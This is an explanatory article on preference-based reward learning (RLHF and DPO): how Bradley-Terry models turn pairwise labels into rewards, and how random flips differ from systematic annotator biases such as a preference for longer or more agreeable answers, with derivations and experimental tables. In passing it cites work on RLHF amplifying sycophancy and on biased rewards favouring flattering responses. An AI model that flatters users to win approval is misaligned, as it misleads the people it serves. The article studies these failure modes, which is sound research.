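# Robustness of preference-based reward learning to biased human labels

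## How rewards and policies are learned from pairwise labels

Preference-based reward learning trains an AI system from people's choices between its outputs. It suits tasks, such as answering open-ended questions, where nobody can write down a formula for a good output. Developers of chat assistants typically use it after the language model has learned to predict text and imitate good answers. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and use these records to make the model more likely to give the kinds of answers people choose. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has the same goal but takes fewer steps.

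Both methods assume that people's mistakes are random. But people also make consistent errors, such as choosing the longer or more agreeable answer over the better one. The harm these errors do depends on the mathematics used to turn choices into rewards.

### From one comparison to a probability

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) introduces biased feedback with the Linda problem, a classic from the psychology of judgement. The prompt describes Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations, and asks which of two statements is more probable. One response is that Linda is a bank teller, and the other is that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, but it cannot be more probable than the first because every feminist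 bank teller is a bank teller.

An annotator is a person who makes such choices for a training set. Each choice produces one preference label, which consists of the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected response $y_l$ (the loser). The label doesn't record why the annotator chose that response or how sure they were.

Learning from labels requires a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, standing for its true quality, and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two rewards:

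$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\rho\,[r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. With $\rho = 1$, a reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

The rationality coefficient $\rho$ describes how consistently the person picks the better response. At $\rho = 0$ the person picks either response with equal probability, and in the limit as $\rho$ approaches infinity the person always picks the one with the higher reward. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat many kinds of human feedback, including demonstrations and physical corrections of a robot, as choices in which each option has a probability proportional to $\exp(\rho \times \text{reward})$. A comparison is the simplest case, with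 two explicit options. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form on the grounds that, of all choice rules whose average reward falls short of the best available by a given amount, it has the highest entropy and so assumes the least beyond that shortfall.

Most work on language models sets $\rho$ to 1, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. This is justified only if $\rho$ is the same for every annotator and every pair. In that case, doubling every reward and halving $\rho$ leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so $\rho$ cannot be estimated from labels without some outside calibration of the reward. When the reward's scale cannot adjust to compensate, a wrong value of $\rho$ can make the inferred reward less accurate. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating $\rho$ is particularly harmful.

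### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that gives each response a numerical score $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. It is often a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model with $\rho = 1$, which means minimising

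$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the labelled pairs. A pair with equal scores contributes about 0.69 to the loss. The contribution falls to 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2.

Suppose many people label the same pair, and a share $p$ of them choose $y_1$. Let $d$ be the model's score for $y_1$ minus its score for $y_2$. The average loss is $-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$, which is smallest when $\sigma(d) = p$, or $d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If 75 of 100 annotators choose the feminist bank teller, the best-fitting reward model scores that answer $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ above the correct one. The fitted difference depends only on how often people choose each answer, whatever their reasons.

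### From a reward to a policy

A language model that answers prompts is, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a policy: a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. The second stage of RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses drawn from $\pi$; it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model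 is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution if the policy may be any distribution at all. Writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the task into minimising the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)$ over responses from $\pi$. Now define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

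where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is smallest, at zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

So the best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, a reward difference of 1.1 makes the higher-reward one 3 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$ and 9 times as likely when $\beta = 0.5$. $Z(x)$ is infeasible to compute because it sums over every possible response. RLHF therefore approximates the best policy with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy.

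### The DPO loss, step by step

DPO removes both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov's group start from the exponential solution and run it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Every reward function thus has an expression in terms of its own optimal policy, with one awkward term, $\beta\log Z(x)$. That term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

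$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

What remains is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$. Each response then has a score that comes from the policy itself:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

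This score is the implicit reward of the policy, and a response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely than it was. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt, so the lost constant is harmless. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarisation.

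Each gradient step on the loss raises the probability of the chosen response $y_w$ and lowers that of the rejected response $y_l$, with a weight of $\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$. The weight is near 1 when the policy ranks the rejected response far above the chosen one, and near 0 when it ranks it far below. A wrong label therefore gets one of the larger weights when the policy already ranks the pair correctly.

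The derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the network cannot express the true reward, DPO finds the nearest reward it can express, where nearness depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. The paper's smallest example has three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter that can only raise the first response's probability by lowering the second's. If most of the comparisons are between the first and third responses, the labels correctly favour the first, so DPO raises its probability. The second response, which is the best, then loses probability, and the average reward falls below its starting value. The example assumes unlimited labels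 that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a poor DPO policy does not prove that the labels were bad. Two-stage RLHF with the same restricted policy cannot reduce the average reward in this way.

### Two coefficients that papers call beta

The coefficient $\rho$ describes the annotator and belongs to the model of how labels arise, while $\beta$ limits the policy and can be set freely by the developer. Much of the literature writes both as beta. Jeon and colleagues and Horter and colleagues use the letter for the rationality coefficient, while the DPO paper uses it for the KL coefficient. Other papers invert the KL coefficient. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give the penalty a weight of $\beta^{-1}$, so a larger beta in their theorems means the policy moves further from the reference.

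DPO makes the confusion worse because its loss combines the two coefficients. If annotators choose with a rationality coefficient $\rho$ other than 1, the derivation above puts the product $\beta\rho$ in front of the log-ratios. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, derives this with a noise scale $s_a = 1/\rho$ and notes that the labels provide information only about the combination. A developer who sets "beta" to 0.1 may be assuming annotators with $\rho = 1$ and a light KL penalty, or noisier annotators and a heavier penalty, and the loss is the same in both cases.

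| Source | Symbol | Role | In terms of β and ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | β | KL coefficient | β |
| Jeon and colleagues | β | rationality coefficient | ρ |
| Horter and colleagues | β | rationality coefficient | ρ |
| Shapira and colleagues | β | inverse of the KL coefficient | 1/β |
| Kruzhilov | λ | KL coefficient | β |
| Kruzhilov | β | coefficient in the DPO loss | βρ |

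### Agreeing with labels and agreeing with quality

The standard test of a reward model is its accuracy on labelled pairs held back from training. Accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response that the annotator chose. The same test works for a DPO-trained policy. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, count a pair as an error when the implicit reward of the chosen response is no higher than that of the rejected one.

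Random guessing picks the preferred response in 50% of pairs, and reward models' accuracy varies widely above that level. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with human choices on samples of 120 to 376 pairs, excluding ties. Accuracy ranged from 57% for the public model on coding to 88% for the proprietary model on mathematics. Perfect accuracy is usually impossible because annotators disagree. If they split 75 to 25 on every pair, even the true reward function would match only 75% of their labels.

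Accuracy in this sense measures agreement with annotators, not whether a reward model prefers better answers. Testing the latter requires a way to establish which answer is better without asking for a preference. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) do this for most of their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*. A program checks whether a response obeyed an instruction such as avoiding the letter u, and for mathematics the team combined majority voting with a manual check of every item. The reward model must usually find one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. No such check exists for the tone of a condolence letter. There, "true quality" has to mean something like the preference a person would express without the bias, which is how Horter and colleagues define their target.

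The two measures give opposite results on the Linda pair, because a reward model that prefers the feminist bank teller agrees with most of the labels but violates the laws of probability. Testing the model on more held-out labels from the same annotators would not expose the error, and comparing annotators with one another may not either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can bias many annotators in the same direction at once, in which case their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

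Accuracy also measures only whether the reward model puts two scores in the right order, whereas the optimal policy depends exponentially on the difference between them, so accuracy may not predict how a trained policy will behave. Malik and colleagues trained policies against different reward models and found that one with high accuracy could still produce a poor policy if the two came from different model families.

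### The assumption that labels are unbiased

All of these methods assume that each comparison is a "noisy but unbiased measurement of the quality gap", as Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) put it in *BA-DPO*. The quality gap is the difference in true reward, $r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)$.

One way to derive the Bradley-Terry model is to assume that an annotator perceives each response's true reward plus a private error, and picks the response with the larger total. If the two errors are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), their difference follows a logistic distribution centred at zero. This gives the Bradley-Terry formula, with $\rho$ equal to one over the scale of the errors. The derivation assumes that annotators are unbiased, in the sense that no feature of a response, such as its length or how flattering it is, shifts the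 error distribution.

Under that condition, noise only increases the number of labels needed. With enough labels, the share of annotators who choose $y_1$ approaches $\sigma(\rho \times \text{quality gap})$, the fitted score difference approaches $\rho$ times the quality gap, and the better response gets the higher score however noisy the individual choices were. If annotators instead add a bonus $b$ to whichever response is longer, the fitted difference approaches $\rho \times (\text{quality gap} + b)$ when $y_1$ is longer. More labels make the estimate of that sum more precise but don't separate the quality gap from the bonus.

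## Random labelling errors and systematic bias

The bonus for longer responses is one of several ways labels can differ from true quality. Whether more labels correct an error depends on its cause.

### From random flips to a directional bias

Take a pair in which $y_1$ is the better response, and let $p$ be the probability that an annotator chooses it under the Bradley-Terry model. A random flip reverses the label with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$, for instance because the annotator clicked the wrong button. The share of labels in favour of $y_1$ becomes

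$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Random flips move the share of labels favouring the better response towards 50%, but move it past 50% only if the flip rate $\varepsilon$ exceeds one half. With $\rho = 1$ and a quality gap of 1, the share before flips, $p$, is 73.1%. A flip rate of 20% lowers the share to $q = 63.9\%$, and the learned gap, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, falls from 1 to 0.57, so the better response still gets the higher score. Larger gaps shrink by a greater proportion. At the same flip rate, a gap of 3 shrinks to 1.22, and the learned gap never exceeds 1.39, however large the true gap is.

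Annotators also err more often when two responses are close in quality. The Bradley-Terry model already includes this kind of error, and the error does not change the order of the scores. In this model with $\rho = 1$, people pick the worse response in 48% of choices when the scores differ by 0.1, but in only 5% when they differ by 3.

The chance of a labelling error can also depend on other features of the responses. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, use the term instance-dependent noise for errors whose probability varies with the input. They show that the expected training loss is then an average of the loss on the true label and the loss on wrong labels, with the wrong labels weighted by the error probability for that input. For comparisons, this means each pair has its own $\varepsilon$ in the formula above. With enough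 labels, the learned reward ranks pairs correctly where annotators err less than half the time and reverses the order of the rest.

A directional bias produces such reversals in a predictable place. The bonus $b$ need not be for length: let $a_i$ be 1 if response $y_i$ has whatever attribute annotators favour and 0 otherwise. With $\rho = 1$ the choice probability is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\text{quality gap} + b\,(a_1 - a_2)\big)$$

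Suppose $y_1$ is better by 0.5, but $y_2$ is longer and annotators give the longer response a bonus of 1.0. The perceived difference is $-0.5$, so annotators choose the better response only 37.8% of the time and the reward model learns the wrong order. Adding labels makes this error more certain. A majority of 11 annotators picks the better response about 20% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so less than 1% of the time. With the random flips above, the same increase in annotators raises the majority's accuracy from 83% to more than 99%.

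The bonus reverses every pair in which the worse response has the attribute and the quality gap is smaller than $b$. It has no effect on pairs where both responses have the attribute or neither does. If the longer response is also better by 0.5, the bias raises the share of correct choices from 62% to 82%. A biased dataset can therefore look quite accurate overall if responses with the attribute are usually better.

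*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates systematic bias in a synthetic experiment where each item has 20 numerical features and its true reward is a weighted sum of them. A biased teacher uses the true weights plus $\mu v$, where $v$ is a random direction fixed for the whole trial and $\mu$ sets the strength of the bias. As $\mu$ grows, the teacher disagrees with the true reward on more pairs, and its errors always lean in the same direction.

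Small biases of this kind are hard to notice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives the example of a shift in the choice rate from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the learned gap. Detecting this shift with reasonable confidence takes about 1,100 labels on comparable pairs and an independent reason to think the rate should have been 50%.

### When preference optimisation survives random flips

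Im and Li prove that preference optimisation can tolerate a great deal of random flipping if the data are easy to separate. In their setup each prompt belongs to one of two groups, and the preferred response is one token for the first group and a different token for the second. The model represents each prompt as a vector of $d$ numbers, and the vectors of each group cluster around their own direction. A concentration parameter $\gamma$ grows as the clusters tighten. If the angle between the two directions is large enough, and there are $N$ labelled prompts, the guarantee covers flip rates up to

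$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $O(\cdot)$ stands for a term of at most that order. Within this range, the error rate on new pairs is at most a constant times $\exp\!\big(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\big)$. For a model like Llama, with $d = 4096$, that is close to zero unless the clusters are very loose.

More labels raise the tolerable flip rate towards one half, but the number needed rises steeply. For loose or poorly separated clusters, the number of labels must grow at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, up to logarithmic factors. Raising the flip rate $\varepsilon$ from 20% to 40% multiplies that figure by nine, and halving the concentration $\gamma$ multiplies it by four. As the flip rate nears 50%, the error rate rises almost linearly towards one half, and at exactly 50% the labels carry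 no information. The theorem covers training that stops after a limited number of steps, as fine-tuning usually does to avoid overfitting.

Im and Li checked the pattern by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on statements from Anthropic's model-written evaluations, with 0 to 50% of the labels flipped. One set of statements concerned willingness to make acausal trades, and the other a desire to remove safety precautions. The average vectors of the two classes were 18.3 apart in the first set and 5.1 apart in the second. Accuracy stayed stable up to higher flip rates on the first set, but soon began to fall linearly on the second. DPO and two related losses gave similar results. The instruction-tuned version of the model separated the classes best and tolerated flips best. A 3B model did worst on both measures, so robustness depends partly on the model.

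These datasets have unusually clean labels. Ordinary preference data may be much worse, although nobody knows the true error rates. Pan and colleagues estimated them with Cleanlab, a tool for finding suspicious labels. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer and 6.1% of UltraFeedback, but 39% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. Cleanlab compares labels with a model's predictions, so a high figure may mean that annotators were careless or that the responses were hard to rank. This kind of check would probably miss a bias that most annotators share, because a shared bias makes labels easier to predict.

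Im and Li also expect their theorem to hold when each label has its own flip probability, with the average in place of $\varepsilon$, because the proof depends on the number of wrong labels. The extension seems justified only if the flips are unrelated to the content. If the wrong labels all fall on pairs where the better response was longer, the model can learn a rule from them even when they are few.

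### Errors that depend on features

In simulated control tasks, the experimenter knows the true reward and can choose which labels to corrupt. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built an early benchmark of this kind, *B-Pref*, because using real people to evaluate every algorithm would have been too slow. Their simulated teachers compare short clips of a robot's movement and make specified kinds of mistakes. *RIME* (2024) defines several of these teachers. An "oracle" teacher always prefers the clip with the higher total reward, an "equal" teacher declares a tie when the totals are close, and a "mistake" teacher flips the oracle's label with fixed probability $\varepsilon$.

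The RIME method cleans noisy preference data by keeping labels that are close to the reward model's own predictions and reversing labels that conflict strongly with them. It works well when up to about 30% of labels are flipped uniformly at random.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME against errors that depend on what the clips contain. They corrupted 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of labels in three simulated walking and running tasks, and concentrated the errors in various places:

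- pairs of similar clips
- pairs whose clips differ greatly in the torque on the robot's joints
- pairs to which the current reward model gives nearly equal scores
- combinations of these, such as similar clips about which the reward model is also uncertain

The table shows the average final return over five runs, where higher is better and the maximum is about 1,000.

| Where the errors fall | Walker, 10% | Walker, 40% | HalfCheetah, 10% | HalfCheetah, 40% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 40% |
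|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | 848 | 120 | 652 | 309 | 575 | 102 |
| Similar clips | 777 | 360 | 585 | 270 | 443 | 89 |
| Large torque difference | 905 | 271 | 642 | 114 | 568 | 107 |
| Reward model uncertain | 918 | 113 | 550 | 2 | 460 | 120 |
| Similar and uncertain | 762 | 170 | 562 | 0 | 326 | 91 |

Structured errors were often worse than uniform ones. On HalfCheetah, the agent failed to learn at all when 40% of labels were wrong and the errors fell on pairs for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain. At a 10% error rate, the noise types that Li and colleagues propose did more damage than uniform flips in 83% of comparisons across the three tasks.

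In many cases, though, systematic errors did less harm than uniform flips. Performance on Walker was better with a 40% error rate concentrated on similar clips than with 40% uniform flips. Li and colleagues note that similar clips tend to have similar rewards, so getting their order wrong has little effect. They suspect that errors linked to high torque are sometimes easier to handle because RIME can recognise the pattern. Even errors designed to evade RIME's filter did less harm than uniform flips on Walker, with a return of 822 against 633 at the 20% rate. The standard deviations are often above 100, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

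Cleaning the data didn't reliably help either. Li and colleagues compared RIME, which tries to filter out wrong labels, with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which have no explicit defence against them. Another method beat RIME in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. SURF often did worst, perhaps because it creates additional labels with its own reward model and so multiplies the errors. RUNE was usually the most stable.

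Replacing the scripted teacher with a vision-language model gave an even clearer exception. In CartPole, where the task is to keep a pole upright, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chose wrongly in 46% of comparisons, yet training on its labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for uniform flips at the same rate. Most of the Qwen model's errors involved nearly identical images, so the learned reward still penalised a falling pole. A larger model chose wrongly in only 7% of comparisons, but training on its labels reached −158, worse than the −22 for uniform flips at that rate, though that result comes from a single run.

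The error rate alone is a poor guide to the harm caused by labelling errors. The harm also depends on how much the clips in each mislabelled pair differ in quality, and on whether the errors push the reward model in a consistent direction. Errors on similar clips need not favour any particular kind of movement.

### Flips that favour one attribute

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared the effects of random and directional label flips on a language model. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's HH comparisons after flipping some of the labels, either at random or according to response length. The length-based flips created a bias towards shorter responses, the opposite of the bias usually found in people. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs for DPO, Dr. DPO (a variant designed to tolerate wrong labels) and the paper's own method, GAPO,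 which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking a small change to the policy could reverse.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random | Dr. DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
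| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

At a flip rate of 20%, random errors reduce DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs by less than half a percentage point, while length-dependent errors reduce it by nine points. Dr. DPO is more accurate than DPO at every rate of random flips, but less accurate at length-dependent flip rates of 20% and above. When 40% of labels are flipped in a length-dependent way, Dr. DPO ranks most held-out pairs incorrectly, which is worse than random guessing.

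A plausible reason is that Dr. DPO, like RIME, uses the model it is training to identify suspicious labels. It gives less weight to labels that are improbable under the policy. Once the policy has learned to prefer short responses, those are the correct labels rather than the biased ones. GAPO is more robust but also loses most of its advantage over chance, and at 40% it only ties with DPO.

The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. DPO's accuracy is lower at 10% length-dependent flips than at 20%, which suggests considerable variation between runs. The original HH labels are also noisy, which limits how high any method can score. Still, the gap between the two kinds of flip is too large and too consistent for either problem to explain.

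### Shifts in the rating scale

One test appears to show that systematic errors are almost harmless. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models on graded comparisons, in which the annotator also says how much better one response is, on a scale from −3 to +3. Their model learns thresholds that divide score differences into grades. For example, a difference above the highest threshold corresponds to "significantly better".

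Researchers corrupted training labels from HelpSteer2 with what they call systematic shift noise. Accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 84.3% with clean labels and stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% when they shifted 25% to 100% of the labels. Replacing labels with random grades lowered accuracy much more, to 75.7% when half the labels were random and to 53.2% when all were.

The shift moves each grade up or down one step with equal probability, so despite its name it favours neither direction. A label of +1 becomes 0 or +2, so even when every label is corrupted, a preference can become a tie but never a preference for the other response. A true tie becomes a slight preference for one of the responses.

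Systematic misuse of the scale could also be harmless. If annotators record every slight preference as a strong one, the model can lower its thresholds and keep the same rewards. If they favour whichever response comes first, the model can compensate by using different thresholds for positive and negative grades. But thresholds cannot cancel a bonus for length, because they are the same for every pair, while the sign of the bonus depends on which response is longer. The bonus therefore ends up in the reward.

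The effect of bias also depends on whether people rate single responses or compare two. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) trains a model to predict simulated people's ratings of single responses from the scores of several AI judges. The model still explained more than half the variance in ratings when 30% of the simulated people made random errors of up to 3 points. Consistently rating up to 2 points too high or too low did more harm, as did using only part of the scale. The explained variance fell below 40% when half the people rated in these ways. In a comparison, a person who rates everything 2 points too high does no damage, because the error is the same for both responses and cancels out.

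### Learning from a wrong model of the person

In all these cases, people choose differently from how the learning algorithm assumes they do. Most of the general theory of such mismatches is about demonstrations, where a person performs a task and an algorithm infers which reward would explain the behaviour.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how wrong the inferred reward can be when the model of the person is slightly wrong. They measure the model's error as the KL divergence between the person's actual and assumed behaviour, and the reward error as the squared distance between the true parameters $\theta^*$ and the inferred ones $\tilde\theta$. Their first result is that for any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that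 tolerance of the model but for whom the reward error is more than half its largest possible value.

The proof alters the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data. In the paper's example, the person picks a number between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ determines whether the reward favours low or high numbers. The person behaves as the model assumes unless $\theta$ is below 0.001, when numbers in a tiny interval around the observed one become a billion times more likely relative to the rest. With a narrow enough interval, overall behaviour hardly changes. But if the observed number is close to 1, the algorithm infers a high $\theta$ when the true one is almost zero.

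Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely to exist, and their second result excludes them. It assumes that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with curvature of at least $c$. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises cannot become attractive again as it rises further. Under that assumption,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

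where $\pi^*$ is the person's behaviour, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed behaviour, and the average on the right is over the situations $s$ that the person encounters. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound on the squared reward error. Experiments with simulated short-sighted and overconfident people fit this pattern, as did one with ten real people playing a moon-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As Hong and colleagues moved the assumed behaviour from that of a near-perfect pilot towards that of the actual players, the reward error fell.

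The discouraging construction does not transfer directly to comparisons, which offer two options instead of a continuum of actions, but the reassuring bound has a close counterpart. The Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is concave in the score difference, with curvature $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the better response, so a small bias usually causes a small reward error. But when annotators nearly always agree, the curvature is close to zero, and small errors distort the size of the learned difference. With a true difference of 6, annotators choose the better response 99.75% of the time. If occasional slips reduce that to 99%, the learned difference drops to 4.6.

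A small reward error can also reverse the ranking of two responses with similar rewards. In the earlier example, with a gap of 0.5 and a bias of 1.0, the KL divergence between actual and assumed choices is 0.12. With a gap of 0.1 and a bias of 0.2, it is only 0.005, but the worse response still ranks higher.

Pairwise comparisons remove one source of error, mistakes about which options a person considered, because the options are the two responses on the screen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies algorithms that make such mistakes. Its example is a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because the flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper bag. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices. In the worst cases, the algorithm infers the opposite of the true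 reward. Something similar could still happen in a pairwise comparison if an annotator skims a long response and misses the part that makes it better.

Bias can even help an algorithm that models it correctly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as optimism and short-sightedness, in small random decision problems. For seven of the eight, some degree of irrationality let an algorithm with the right model infer the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned far ahead behaved much the same whatever they cared about, but short-sighted drivers revealed their goals, because those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake.

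Chan and colleagues prove that, in some problems with only two actions, noisy behaviour is enough to determine the reward completely, while perfectly rational behaviour gives no information about it. Comparisons show a similar effect. A perfectly consistent annotator always prefers the better response, whether the quality gap is 0.1 or 3. A noisy annotator with $\rho = 1$ prefers it 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 95% of the time when it is 3, so repeated labels show the size of the gap as well as its sign. A known bias can also help. If a perfectly consistent annotator adds a bonus of 1.0 to the longer response, choosing the shorter one shows that it is better by more than 1.0.

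The benefit disappears when the model is wrong. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, treating a systematically irrational person as merely noisy, as the Bradley-Terry model also does, sometimes led to worse conclusions about the reward than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping the initial guess. In many cases, modelling the right type of irrationality was enough, even with the wrong strength. For preference labels, the equivalent would be knowing that annotators favour longer responses without knowing exactly how much.

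## The biases found in human preference labels

Measuring how much annotators favour length itself is difficult, because longer responses are often better. Suppose the longer of two answers wins 62% of comparisons. A quality gap of 0.5 in log-odds with no length bias would produce that rate, and so would a length bias of 0.5 with no quality gap.

A correlational study counts how often chosen and rejected responses in an existing dataset have some attribute, which cannot separate these two explanations. To separate them, a researcher can use controlled pairs, writing two versions of one answer that differ in a single attribute and asking people to choose between them. Much of the evidence on human annotators is correlational, and people's judgments of controlled pairs partly contradict it.

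### Length and formatting in ordinary comparisons

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) looked for seven patterns in large preference datasets. The human data are about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. The paper also examined AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by GPT-4. The table gives the average length of chosen and rejected answers and the share that contain each pattern.

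| Pattern | Chosen by users | Rejected by users | Chosen by GPT-4 | Rejected by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Affirmative tone | 7.3% | 6.5% | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| Emojis | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Links | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

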